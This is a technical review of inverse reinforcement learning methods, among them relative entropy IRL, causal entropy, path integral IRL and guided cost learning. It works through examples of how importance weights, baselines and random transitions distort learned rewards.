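One option is to estimate the policy from the log. The importance weight divides by the estimated action probability at every step, so the errors multiply. If the estimated probabilities are 5% too low at every step, the weight of a 50-step trajectory is too large by a factor of $(1/0.95)^{50}\approx 13$. An error that scaled every trajectory's weight equally would cancel in the self-normalised estimate, but there is no reason to expect a fitted policy's errors to be uniform.

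The other way is to use the unknown policy as the baseline. With $U=\pi$, the ratio is 1 for every trajectory, and the importance weight reduces to $\exp(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^{\tau_n})$, which can be computed without knowing any action probabilities. The recordings are then direct samples from $Q$, and the derivation requires no further approximation.

Without the ratio, the method estimates the reward that explains how the expert differs from the people in the log, rather than from random choice. In the two-action example, the result is 0.81 if those people pick $a$ 80% of the time and −0.75 if they pick it 95% of the time. An analyst who leaves out the ratio but still describes the baseline as uniform will report one of these numbers when the correct value for a uniform baseline is 2.20.

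Comparing the expert with ordinary players is appropriate when the reward is meant to identify what makes the expert better than them, but it can fail badly when the reward is meant to train a new agent from nothing. Suppose that neither the expert nor anyone in a driving log ever leaves the road. The count for driving off the road is then zero in the demonstrations and in every sample, so the gradient for its weight is always zero and the weight never changes. A planner that maximises the learned reward is therefore not discouraged from leaving the road. With a uniform baseline and suitable samples, many trajectories would leave the road, and the same demonstrations would give the feature a negative weight.

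Logs often mix trajectories from many people, which complicates the method because $Q$ is a distribution over whole trajectories. Suppose that half the recordings come from an agent that always picks $a$ and half from one that always picks $b$. At each step, $a$ and $b$ are equally common, as they are for the coin-flipping baseline, but the log contains only the trajectories $aa$ and $bb$, with importance weights $e^{2\theta}$ and 1. The count reaches 1.8 when $e^{2\theta}=9$, so $\theta=\ln 3\approx1.10$, half the value for the coin flip. Each choice of $a$ in this log comes with another, so half as much reward per choice produces the same preference between trajectories. The fitted model also gives zero probability to $ab$ and $ba$, which make up 18% of what the expert does.

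## 2011: the first tests, and what the model gets wrong when outcomes are random

Boularias and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car race, a gridworld and a children's toy called ball-in-a-cup. The race and the gridworld are small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could compare each learned reward with the true one.

They ran three other methods on the same demonstrations. Model-based maximum entropy estimated the transition probabilities from runs of a uniformly random agent, then used them to fit a reward. A "naive" model-free version of maximum margin planning used SARSA, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, to find a near-optimal policy at every gradient step. A nearest-neighbour classifier learned no reward and, in each state, took the expert's most common action in the closest demonstrated states.

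Boularias and colleagues scored each learned reward on the race and the gridworld by computing the optimal policy for it from the true transition probabilities, then measuring how much true reward that policy earned. They did not find the policy by trial and error because the score would then also reflect the quality of the learning algorithm. This is reasonable, but the scores leave out the last step of the method, where someone without a model has to turn the reward into behaviour.

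### The racetrack

The racetrack has 5,100 states, each combining a position with one of 25 velocities. At each step the driver can speed up or slow down along one axis, or do nothing. At low speed these actions work 90% of the time. At high speed they work only 20% of the time, and otherwise the velocity stays the same. A car that would leave the track stays where it is and loses all its speed. The true reward is 5 for reaching the finish line, −1 for driving off the track and 0 for any other step. The expert gave 10 demonstrations of 40 steps, each from a random position on the start line. The learner's three features were the finish line, driving off the track, and a constant equal to 1 in every state.

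Both entropy methods learned rewards close to the true one, and their policies were nearly optimal. The test was easy for the model-based method because Boularias and colleagues gave it the list of possible next states for every state and action, so it only had to estimate the success probabilities. Margin planning did worse because SARSA needed many more trajectories to find a good policy. The plotted trajectory count for margin planning also covers only one gradient step, so the total number it simulated was many times larger. The nearest-neighbour classifier became optimal after 100 demonstrations, ten times as many as the reward-learning methods received.

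Boularias and colleagues do not report the $\delta$ they used to set the margins around the feature counts. For 10 demonstrations, a horizon of 40 and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula gives a margin of 1.7 at $\delta = 0.05$ and 13 at $\delta = 0.95$. If a car reaches the finish line once per run, the discounted count of that feature is at most 1. Under either margin, the baseline would already be close enough to the expert, and the finish line's weight would stay at zero. The method did learn a good reward, so either they used narrower margins or the car collected the finish-line feature repeatedly. Anyone repeating the experiment has to find out which before starting.

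### The gridworld

The second task is a 50×50 grid where the agent starts in a random cell and can move north, south, east or west. A move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the agent lands on a random neighbouring cell. The goal, in the upper-right corner, gives a reward of 1. Every other cell gives a reward of −1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The expert again gave 10 demonstrations, this time of 100 steps each.

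Model-based maximum entropy earned an average reward of zero because it did not learn that the goal was valuable. Boularias and colleagues attribute this mainly to the random starting cell, which made the estimated transition model inaccurate. The grid has 10,000 state-action pairs, and 10 random runs of 100 steps contain only 1,000 moves, so they leave at least nine tenths of the pairs untried. But a learner that assumed moves work the same way in every cell could have estimated a single success probability from a few hundred moves. The result is therefore evidence about inaccurate models, as Boularias and colleagues interpret it, and not about model-based methods in general.

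The relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the expert's using only 10 random runs to estimate the gradient, which is surprisingly few. A random agent spends about one step in 2,500 on any given cell, so a 100-step run reaches the goal at most about 4% of the time, and all 10 runs miss it at least two times in three. When they do, the model's estimated visit count for the goal is zero whatever the reward weights, so each gradient step raises the goal's weight. The method would then learn that the goal is good without estimating how often a random agent reaches it. This explanation assumes that one feature marked the goal and that every gradient step used the same 10 runs, neither of which Boularias and colleagues specify for this task.

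### Ball-in-a-cup

In ball-in-a-cup, a ball hangs on a string below a small cup, and the player moves the cup to toss the ball into it. The states are the positions and velocities of the ball and cup, and the actions are accelerations of the cup. Both are continuous. Boularias and colleagues judged that no model could describe the dynamics accurately, so they compared their method only with margin planning.

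They recorded 17 human movements with motion capture, filtered them to fit their simulator, and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They built the reward features from 29 quantities, including the positions and velocities, their squares, the distance and angle between ball and cup, and whether the ball is in the cup. They localised each quantity in time with ten weighting functions, which gave 290 features.

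There was no true reward to compare with, so they counted how often the ball landed in the cup. Searching all possible policies was infeasible, so they started a local search from the other seven recordings, slightly perturbed so that the ball missed. Averaged over three runs, the search with the learned reward reached a success rate of 100% after 1,000 sampled trajectories, while margin planning needed more.

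Each search began close to a human throw, so the learned reward only had to guide the search correctly near that throw. Success itself was also one of the reward's features. Ten demonstrations can hardly determine 290 weights, but a search that starts near a good movement can succeed with many different weights. The demonstrations came from people, but the trials ran in a simulator, and Boularias and colleagues describe their results as coming from "simulated problems". A comparison on a physical robot followed in 2016.

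The experiments varied the number of sampled trajectories in all three tasks, but not how they were sampled. The sampling policy was uniform on the two grid tasks, and each task had a single horizon. The results therefore don't show how much the choice of samples matters or what happens when the task gets longer.

### Reweighting trajectories also reweights luck

The race and the gridworld both have random outcomes, which the relative entropy model handles incorrectly. It assigns a probability to each whole trajectory, but the agent chooses only the actions, and the environment determines the rest.

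Gleave and Toyer explain the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe path that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so no sensible agent takes it.

Suppose the baseline policy picks each option half the time, and the reward weights are the true ones. The relative entropy model multiplies each trajectory's baseline probability by its exponentiated reward and then normalises:

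| Trajectory | Reward | Probability under the baseline | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, falls into the pit | −100 | 1/4 | about $5\times10^{-45}$ |

In the model, the agent takes the shortcut one time in three and always succeeds. No policy can do this, because half of all shortcuts end in the pit whatever the agent does. An agent that copied only the model's choices would fall one time in six and earn −15.8 on average, compared with the model's average reward of 1.

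Recording more runs would not correct this error, because it would only bring the estimate closer to a distribution that cannot occur. If a random agent makes 1,000 runs, about 250 end in the pit and get importance weights of practically zero. The other 750 get equal weights, so the effective sample size is 750.

After taking the logarithm, the factor of one half for a lucky shortcut is equivalent to subtracting $\ln 2\approx0.69$ from the reward. An outcome with probability $p$ subtracts $-\ln p$, which is about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million outcome. The model therefore gives a trajectory containing that outcome a higher probability than one whose outcomes are certain if its reward is at least 14 higher. But in a real environment, as Gleave and Toyer point out, no policy can produce that trajectory more than one time in a million, however high its reward.

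In their version, the safe path also takes one more step than the shortcut, so discounting lowers the safe path's value. The model favors the shortcut once the safe path's discounted reward falls below $1-\ln 2\approx0.31$.

The same recursion that computes $Z$ contains the error in a single term. In the maximum-entropy model, the log of the partial partition function for action $a$ in state $s$ is

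$$\ln Z_{s,a} = R(s) + \ln\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,Z_{s'}$$

The second term is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and the largest exponential dominates it. For the shortcut it equals $\ln(\tfrac12 e^{1}+\tfrac12e^{-100})\approx 0.31$, and the pit's $-100$ has almost no effect on it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives this formula by giving each step a variable that records whether the step is optimal, setting the probability that it is optimal to the exponential of the reward, and computing the distribution of trajectories given that every step is optimal. Conditioning on a good result selects lucky runs along with skilful ones. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and notes that an agent following them would seek out risk.

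### A missing constraint

The error arises because the 2011 minimisation searches every trajectory distribution whose expected feature counts are close enough to the expert's. Most of these distributions are impossible in the real environment, because an agent would have to control the random outcomes of its actions to produce them.

Suppose an expert always takes the safe path, and the only constraint is that the model never falls into the pit. The closest distribution to the baseline that meets this constraint is the baseline with the falls removed. It gives the safe path probability 2/3 and the lucky shortcut 1/3, and its relative entropy is $\ln(4/3)\approx 0.29$. The only policy that never falls always takes the safe path, and its relative entropy is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Minimizing relative entropy therefore gives the first distribution, even though no policy can produce it.

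Requiring $P$ to have the form $D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)$, where $D$ gives the environment's probabilities and $\pi$ is some policy, removes these solutions. The factor $D$ then appears in both $P$ and $Q$ and cancels from the relative entropy, which becomes a sum over steps of how much the policy's choices differ from the baseline's.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* interprets the trajectory model as a policy that can change over time. But the minimisation behind the model doesn't require its trajectory distribution to come from a policy, and no policy, even one that changes over time, can take the shortcut regularly and never fall. The maximum-entropy model lacks this requirement too, so the objection applies to both.

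### The reward the model has to invent

Modeling random outcomes incorrectly also leads to a wrong reward. If the expert takes the shortcut one time in a hundred and falls into the pit half of those times, the expert's count for the pit is 0.005.

If the pit is the only feature, the trajectory model matches the expert's number of falls with a weight of −4.2. But the fitted model takes the shortcut 34% of the time, compared with 1% for the expert, because it underestimates the chance of falling on the shortcut. A model that uses the true probabilities can match the number of falls only by avoiding the shortcut, which requires a weight of −9.2.

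Adding a second feature for taking the shortcut lets the trajectory model match the expert exactly, but the shortcut gets a weight of −4.6 and the pit gets zero. The pit gets zero because the expert's shortcuts reach the goal and the pit equally often, just as the baseline's do. The trajectory model treats how often an outcome occurs as evidence of how much the expert likes it, so under this model the even split implies that the expert is indifferent between the two. The model can then account for the expert's caution only as a dislike of the shortcut itself.

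For an expert responding to the true reward of −100, the invented penalty would be 50.5 and the pit's weight would still be zero. A planner using this reward would behave well in the same environment, but would have no reason to avoid the pit in one where the agent could walk directly into it.

Modeling chance correctly does not fully solve this. Under every policy, exactly half of the shortcuts end in the pit, so the data only determine the weight of the shortcut plus half the weight of the pit. A penalty of 4.6 on the shortcut fits as well as a penalty of 9.2 on the pit. But the correct model still allows the true explanation, which the trajectory model rules out.

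### Why the 2011 tests did not expose this

On the racetrack, braking at high speed works one time in five. Suppose that under the true reward, a successful brake prevents one off-track penalty of 1 and everything else is equal. In the trajectory model, the odds of success are then $0.2$ to $0.8e^{-1}$, so braking works about 40% of the time instead of 20%.

The scoring hid much of the effect. Boularias and colleagues gave each learned reward to a planner that used the true transition probabilities, so the planner accounted correctly for random outcomes. An error in the reward weights lowers the score only if it changes which action is best. In the shortcut example, a planner avoids the shortcut whether the weight of the pit is −4.2 or −9.2.

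None of the methods that Boularias and colleagues tested combined an entropy model with a correct treatment of random outcomes. Model-based maximum entropy, as they describe it, uses the same trajectory formula with the transition probabilities multiplied in. Margin planning does not use that formula, since it finds policies that have to work under real outcomes, but a shortage of samples dominated its results.

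In *DERAIL* (2020), Freire, Gleave and colleagues later turned the shortcut into a test called RiskyPath. They wanted each task in their suite to check for a single fault, because many factors affect an algorithm's score on a general task. RiskyPath has only four states, and an algorithm that mishandles random transitions may infer a reward that wrongly favours the risky path.

### Causal entropy

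The usual remedy is older than the 2011 method. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start from the fact that an agent does not know future states when it acts. They define the causal entropy of a policy as the sum over steps of the uncertainty in each action, given only what has happened so far:

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\sum_{t} H(a_t\mid s_1,\ldots,s_t,a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

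They maximise this over policies that match the expert's feature counts, holding the transition probabilities fixed. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the uncertainty in the transitions. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising trajectory entropy therefore rewards actions simply for having uncertain outcomes.

The solution again has a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the task, and it differs from the earlier one in a single place:

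$$\ln Z_{s,a} = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\ln Z_{s'},\qquad Z_s=\sum_a Z_{s,a}$$

The average over next states is now outside the logarithm, so a bad outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The probability of an action is still $Z_{s,a}/Z_s$. The average is $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-100)=-49.5$ for the shortcut and 1 for the safe path. The policy therefore takes the shortcut with probability $e^{-50.5}$, or about $10^{-22}$, and half of those attempts end in a fall.

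Ziebart and colleagues also extend the worst-case guarantee of ordinary maximum entropy to tasks where states become known one at a time. They state that the guarantee does not hold for models that maximise another kind of entropy and then average over future states.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two treatments of chance on a pursuit game. Three agents move in turn on a 4×4 grid, and each has its own probability, between 0.2 and 1, that a move succeeds. Each agent likes or dislikes being in the same cell as each of the others. The learner knew the success probabilities and had to predict the agents' moves from five training runs of 40 steps. Over six settings of the game, the causal model predicted the moves consistently better than a model that reweights whole futures. They attribute the difference to the reweighting model, in which an agent incurs a penalty of $\ln T$ "to ignore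 the true stochasticity of the state transition dynamics".

The test is fair in that the agents' moves came from a mixture of optimal policies with different planning horizons, not from the causal model itself. However, it measures prediction, not whether the learned rewards were right. The paper's other experiments, on helicopter control and car repair, compare the causal model with methods of a different kind, so they provide no evidence on this point.

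The change took several steps. In a paper between the two, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues described their 2008 treatment of random outcomes as approximate and proposed an exact one. It maximises entropy relative to the distribution that the transition probabilities produce on their own. Without further constraints, that objective leads back to the trajectory model. But the recursion they printed averages over next states inside the exponent, which is the causal form with a logarithm missing.

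The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still uses the trajectory formula, multiplying in the dynamics to get the trajectory distribution for random environments.

### What the remedy costs when the model is unknown

Causal entropy could in principle be combined with importance weights. Write $V(s)$ for $\ln Z_s$, with the baseline's action probabilities included in the sum over actions. Multiplying the causal policy's action probabilities along a trajectory and leaving out discounting gives the importance weight

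$$\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau - V(s_1) - L(\tau)\Big),\qquad L(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\sum_{s'}T(s_t,a_t,s')V(s')\Big)$$

The term $L(\tau)$ measures luck by comparing, at each transition, the value of the state the agent reached with the average value of the states it might have reached. In the shortcut example, the lucky run has a reward of 1 and luck of 50.5, and the unlucky run has a reward of −100 and luck of −50.5. Subtracting luck from reward leaves −49.5 in the exponent for both, so a run gets no extra weight for being lucky.

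The unknown dynamics still cancel from the ratio, but $L(\tau)$ contains an average over possible next states, including ones that did not occur. Estimating that average from recordings alone requires learning $V$, which changes whenever the reward weights do. Boularias and colleagues introduced importance sampling to avoid solving this kind of problem repeatedly. Their weights need only feature counts and action probabilities because the model leaves out luck.

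### When the fault is harmless

If every action has one certain outcome, $L(\tau)$ is zero and the two recursions are the same. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that the causal and original maximum-entropy models are identical in this case. Gleave and Toyer also require a fixed starting state, and they treat importance-sampled methods as approximations for deterministic environments.

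The trajectory model also reweights the starting state. If runs begin equally often in a place where the agent always earns 2 and a place where it always earns nothing, the model assigns an 88% probability to starting in the better place. The gridworld had random starting cells, so its agent could appear to choose where it began. A separate partition function for each starting state would fix this part of the problem, but each would need enough samples of its own.

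Random outcomes are also harmless if, like a change in the weather that the agent doesn't care about, they have no effect on future reward. $V$ is then the same for every outcome, so the model doesn't favor one over another. Between these cases, the error depends on how much $V$ varies across next states. When $V$ varies little, the trajectory model overrates an action by about half the variance of $V$. A standard deviation of 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the action's value, while a standard deviation of 1 adds about 0.5, nearly as much as the $\ln 2$ penalty for a coin flip.

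The units here are those of the fitted reward, whose scale grows with the expert's consistency. In the two-action example, an expert who picks $a$ 90% of the time gives $\theta\approx2.2$, and one who picks it 99% of the time gives 4.6. Doubling all the reward weights roughly doubles $V$ and so quadruples its variance. The same slippery road therefore distorts the estimate more for a very consistent driver than for an erratic one.

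## 2011 to 2013: sampling near the demonstrations and leaving out the weights

Random sampling was enough for the small grids of the 2011 tests, but when a task is long or its actions are continuous, it rarely produces trajectories good enough to compare usefully with an expert's. Even in the two-action example, a random agent matches the expert's average of 45 choices of $a$ in 50 steps only about twice in a billion runs. Random motions of a robot arm almost never end in a grasp. Path integral inverse reinforcement learning instead samples near the demonstrations. It adds noise to the expert's trajectory and fits a reward under which the original does better than the noisy copies. Two versions appeared between 2011 and 2013, both without importance weights.

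### When noise and control share a channel

Path integral methods solve control problems by averaging over noisy trajectories. Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal (2010), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills in high dimensions*, used this approach in the algorithm Policy Improvement with Path Integrals (PI²), which they tried on a robot dog. Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, used the same mathematics to infer the cost that an expert minimises. A cost is a negative reward, so a cost weight is a reward weight with its sign reversed.

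They consider a system whose state $x$ changes according to

$$\dot x = f(x) + G(x)\,(u+\varepsilon)$$

Here $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, $u$ is the control, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. $G$ determines how both $u$ and $\varepsilon$ act on the state, so the noise enters through the same channels as the control. A trajectory's total cost $S(\tau)$ is a cost for the states it visits plus a control cost of $\tfrac12 u^\top R u$ per unit of time.

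Aghasadeghi and Bretl then require that $\lambda R^{-1} = \Sigma$ for some constant $\lambda$. This makes control cheap where the noise is strong and expensive where it is weak. They defend it on the grounds that a noisy channel needs more control authority. Under this condition, the probability of a trajectory under optimal control is proportional to $\exp(-S(\tau)/\lambda)$. For a set of $K$ sampled trajectories they write

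$$P(\tau_m) = \frac{e^{-S(\tau_m)/\lambda}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-S(\tau_k)/\lambda}}$$

This is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them.

The condition also connects the formula to the relative entropy model. The control cost depends on how far the trajectory's velocity departs from $f$. Dividing it by $\lambda$ and substituting the condition gives

$$\frac12\sum_j \Big(\frac{x_{j+1}-x_j}{\Delta t}-f_j\Big)^{\!\top}\big(G\Sigma G^\top\big)^{-1}\Big(\frac{x_{j+1}-x_j}{\Delta t}-f_j\Big)\Delta t$$

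If $G$ is constant, this is, up to a constant, the negative log-probability that noise alone would have produced the trajectory. So $\exp(-S/\lambda)$ is proportional to the trajectory's probability without control times an exponentiated reward for the states visited. The model is therefore a relative entropy model whose baseline policy applies no control.

For these systems, unlike in the shortcut example, the trajectory model also treats random outcomes correctly. Any random push could also have come from a control at a matching cost, so in continuous time, from a fixed starting state, some policy produces exactly the model's distribution. But the noise must enter only where the controls do, and computing the control cost requires knowing $f$ and $G$.

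### Fit, plan, add, repeat

A finite set of samples may lack a trajectory that the learned cost would rank above the demonstration. Aghasadeghi and Bretl look for such trajectories and add them:

1. Fit the cost weights to the current set, which includes the demonstrations, so that the demonstrations are as probable as possible. For each feature, take the logarithm of the demonstrations' count divided by the model's, and subtract it from the weight. Repeat until the weights settle. A feature that the demonstrations collect more than the model does becomes cheaper.
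2. Use PI² to find the trajectory with the lowest cost under these weights.
3. Add that trajectory to the set.
4. Measure the gap in cost between the demonstration and the cheapest other trajectory in the set, under the current weights. Stop if the gap has barely changed since the last round, and otherwise return to step 1.

In the two-step task, $\theta$ grows without limit if the four random runs are $ab$, $ba$, $bb$ and $bb$, because none of them is $aa$. But any positive $\theta$ leads the planner to produce $aa$. With $aa$ added to the sampled runs, the fit settles at $\theta\approx 2.29$, close to the correct 2.20.

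However, the planner's trajectory then counts as much as a random run, although it wasn't drawn at random. Adding a second copy of $aa$ would lower $\theta$ to 1.72. A set would not keep an exact duplicate, but in a continuous space the planner can return many slightly different versions of the same trajectory, and each one changes the estimate. The loop also has to solve a planning problem every round, which Boularias and colleagues had avoided. Aghasadeghi and Bretl note that it resembles Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

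They tested the loop on a simulated point mass moving in a plane from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The controller was a dynamic movement primitive, a formula that pulls the mass towards a goal while adjustable parameters shape the route. The true cost contained six features, each a sum of many Gaussian bumps with random positions and shapes. It also penalised missing the goal, still moving on arrival and control effort, but the learner was given these terms, so it estimated only six weights.

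PI² produced the only demonstration, a trajectory optimal under the true cost. Adding noise around it gave 50 rollouts. Aghasadeghi and Bretl report that the estimated cost improved over the rounds, as measured by how much more the best candidate trajectory cost than the demonstration under the true weights. They call the results preliminary and leave comparison with other methods to future work.

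The test favoured the method because the demonstration, the rollouts and the planner all used the same family of controllers, which head for the goal whatever their parameters are. The noise also entered through those parameters, so the rollouts were not samples from the noise model underlying the softmax.

### Noisy copies of each demonstration

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied the idea to robot arms, with a fixed set of samples and no planning loop. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning for Predicting Human Reaching*, later used the method to predict how people move when they share a workspace, and they set out its objective. With the original penalty included, it is

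$$\min_w \; -\sum_{i=1}^{D} \ln\frac{e^{-w\cdot\Phi_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-w\cdot\Phi_{i,k}}} \;+\; \rho\sum_j |w_j|$$

where $w$ holds the cost weights, $\Phi_i$ the feature counts of demonstration $i$, and $\Phi_{i,k}$ those of its $k$-th noisy copy. Each demonstration competes only with its own copies.

The copies come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the demonstration. Independent noise at every moment would make an arm jerk, and almost any cost function that includes smoothness would heavily penalise such a motion. The covariance is therefore chosen to favour deviations with low acceleration, so the copies vary smoothly around the original.

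The objective is convex. Its second term is an $L_1$ penalty like the one the 2011 margins produce, except that all features share one constant $\rho$, which Mainprice and colleagues suggest choosing by validation. Kalakrishnan and colleagues use the penalty to select features. Their optimiser, a variant of a standard quasi-Newton method, searches one region at a time in which no weight changes sign, which avoids the kinks at zero. In the earlier *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2015) left out the penalty because their weights were sparse enough without it. They trained on only seven reaching motions.

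Because the copies stay close to the demonstration, the expert only needs to be locally optimal. Suppose a person reaches around the left of an obstacle when the right would have been shorter. All the copies also pass on the left, so the fit needs a cost function that is lower for this path than for slightly different left-hand paths. A sum over all trajectories would include the right-hand route, and the weights would have to account for the person not taking it. Requiring only local optimality matters for a model of a human upper body with 23 degrees of freedom, because finding the globally best motion among obstacles is intractable. In 2012, Levine and Koltun also relaxed the requirement of global optimality, by approximating the reward near each demonstration.

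Kalakrishnan and colleagues tried the method on two problems. The first was inverse kinematics. An arm with spare joints can hold its hand in one place in many postures, and they learned a cost function for choosing among them. The second was motion planning, where they learned a cost function over whole trajectories and gave it to a planner for grasping and manipulation. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows people demonstrating by moving the robot's arm by hand, either into a preferred posture for grasping a flashlight or along the full path to the grasp.

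Kalakrishnan and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. Later results were mixed. Mainprice and colleagues found that in most cases it predicted human reaches better than their baselines, which included hand-tuned costs. But in *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) found that relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning outperformed Kalakrishnan's method in simulated control tasks.

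### The sampler becomes the baseline

Replacing $w$ with $-\theta$ shows what the missing importance weights do. Demonstration $i$ then contributes

$$\theta\cdot\Phi_i - \ln\sum_k e^{\theta\cdot\Phi_{i,k}}$$

to the quantity being maximised. Apart from a constant, this is the estimated dual of the relative entropy method with every ratio $U/\pi$ equal to 1. As with recordings from an unknown policy, the sampling distribution becomes the baseline, which here is the noise around each demonstration. Mainprice and colleagues describe the fixed sampler in similar terms, as a prior on the kinematic properties of the motion.

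Finn and colleagues object that dropping the importance weights gives an "inconsistent likelihood estimate", meaning one that does not converge to the right answer as the number of samples grows. They define the partition function as $\int \exp(-c(\tau))\,d\tau$, where $c$ is the cost, so every trajectory counts equally before the cost is applied. Without importance weights, the estimate from samples of $q$ converges to $\int q(\tau)\exp(-c(\tau))\,d\tau$ instead, which is the right partition function only if the reference is $q$ rather than uniform. The objection therefore holds for anyone who intends a uniform reference, or who uses the learned cost as if the reference were uniform.

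The two-action example shows the size of the effect. Make noisy copies of each demonstration by flipping every action with a fixed probability, and leave out the penalty. With many copies, the fit gives:

| Chance of flipping each action | Learned $\theta$ | How often a policy based on $\theta$ alone picks $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 20% | 1.43 | 81% |
| 10% | 1.25 | 78% |
| 1% | 1.11 | 75% |

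At 50% noise the copies are random behaviour, and the result agrees with the uniform baseline. As the noise shrinks, $\theta$ falls towards $\ln 3\approx1.10$, half the correct value for a uniform baseline. It stays positive because the expert usually picks $a$, so most flips make a copy worse than its original. With a single baseline, $\theta$ can reach zero or change sign.

The last column falls below the expert's 90% because it leaves out the baseline. Omitting the weights caused an error in the same direction in a point-mass test by Finn and colleagues, where the average trajectory was roughly right but the variance was too high.

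Keeping the baseline in the planner's objective would correct this, but on a new task there is no demonstration to centre it on. Similarly, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015) point out in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* that local methods rely on good reference trajectories, which may not be available at test time.

The importance weights would be simple to restore in principle, because the density of the Gaussian noise is known. But a reaching motion with 23 degrees of freedom at 100 time points has 2,300 coordinates, so when the cost weights are zero, the logarithm of $1/q$ has a standard deviation of about 34 across samples. One copy would then usually outweigh all the others combined. Leaving the weights out avoids this problem but changes the baseline.

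### What nearby samples cannot determine

If the expert is strictly better than every copy, the demonstrations do not determine the size of the weights. Scaling up all the weights makes the demonstrations more probable, so only the penalty limits their size. Suppose the expert in the two-action example always picks $a$ and the penalty is $0.05|\theta|$ per step. Then $\theta$ is 1.56 if the copies flip 20% of the actions, 0.75 if they flip 10%, and zero if they flip 5% or fewer. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson, in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, likewise note that a demonstration can reveal at best the ratios between weights.

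Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson used the method to learn how sensitive soft objects are from the way a person pushes a probe between them, as a surgeon might between organs. The method assumes that every random variation of a demonstration is worse than the demonstration itself, but people are not that precise. When a variation deformed no object more than the demonstration did, Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson used the variation as the demonstration instead.

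Their application also shows that a local fit gives an object a meaningless weight if neither the demonstrations nor the copies touch it. Removing samples can cause the same problem. Mainprice and colleagues discarded copies that collided with the surroundings, so collisions could not affect the fit. In the 2015 study, they set the weight of the planner's obstacle cost by hand.

Even when the samples touch every object, the weights may not be comparable. If one demonstration shows a choice between objects 1 and 2 and another a choice between objects 3 and 4, nothing determines whether object 1 is more sensitive than object 3. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson addressed this with a program that requests particular demonstrations. It builds a ranking of the objects, picks a neighbouring pair whose order is still unknown, and places virtual walls that guide the person between those two objects.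 Without the walls, people sometimes pushed only against the least sensitive objects. The program was designed to need fewer demonstrations than covering every neighbouring pair, which would have taken 12 in a test environment with six objects.

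## 2016: guided cost learning and its tests against fixed samples

Random runs of a long task rarely come close to the expert's performance, and noisy copies of a demonstration cover only trajectories near it. In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues replaced the fixed sample set with a sampling policy that changes along with the learned cost. A neural network computes this cost, $c_\theta(\tau)$, from a robot's raw state. Their model has no baseline policy, which at a fixed horizon is equivalent to using a uniform one.

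### The best sampler depends on the answer

The estimate of $Z(\theta)$ is least noisy when the sampling distribution $q(\tau)$ is proportional to $\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))$. In the two-step task with a reward weight of $\ln 9$, this means picking $a$ nine times in ten. This policy produces $aa$ with probability 0.81, and the exponentiated reward of $aa$ is 81, so the importance weight of $aa$ is 100. The weights of $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$ are also 100. Since $Z$ is $(1+9)^2=100$, any single run gives its exact value.

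But a learner can't choose this policy without knowing that $\theta=\ln 9$, the value it is trying to find. Finn and colleagues therefore alternated between small updates to the cost and to the sampling policy, using importance weights to correct for the policy lagging behind the cost. A policy matched to $\theta=1.22$ picks $a$ 77% of the time. If $\theta$ has since moved to 2.20, 25 runs of that policy still have an effective sample size of about 21, compared with 9 for a random agent.

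### The loss for a neural-network cost

With $N$ demonstrations and $M$ sampled trajectories, the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, with an importance-sampling estimate in place of $Z$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \ln\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Writing $w_j=\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))/q(\tau_j)$, its gradient is

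$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac1N\sum_{i}\frac{dc_\theta}{d\theta}(\tau_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\frac{dc_\theta}{d\theta}(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A step down this gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, most of all for samples with large importance weights. For a linear cost, the gradient is the same as the 2011 gradient without the margins. For a neural network, backpropagation computes the derivative of each trajectory's cost, and the importance weights only scale it. However, the loss is no longer convex, so gradient descent can end in a poor local minimum.

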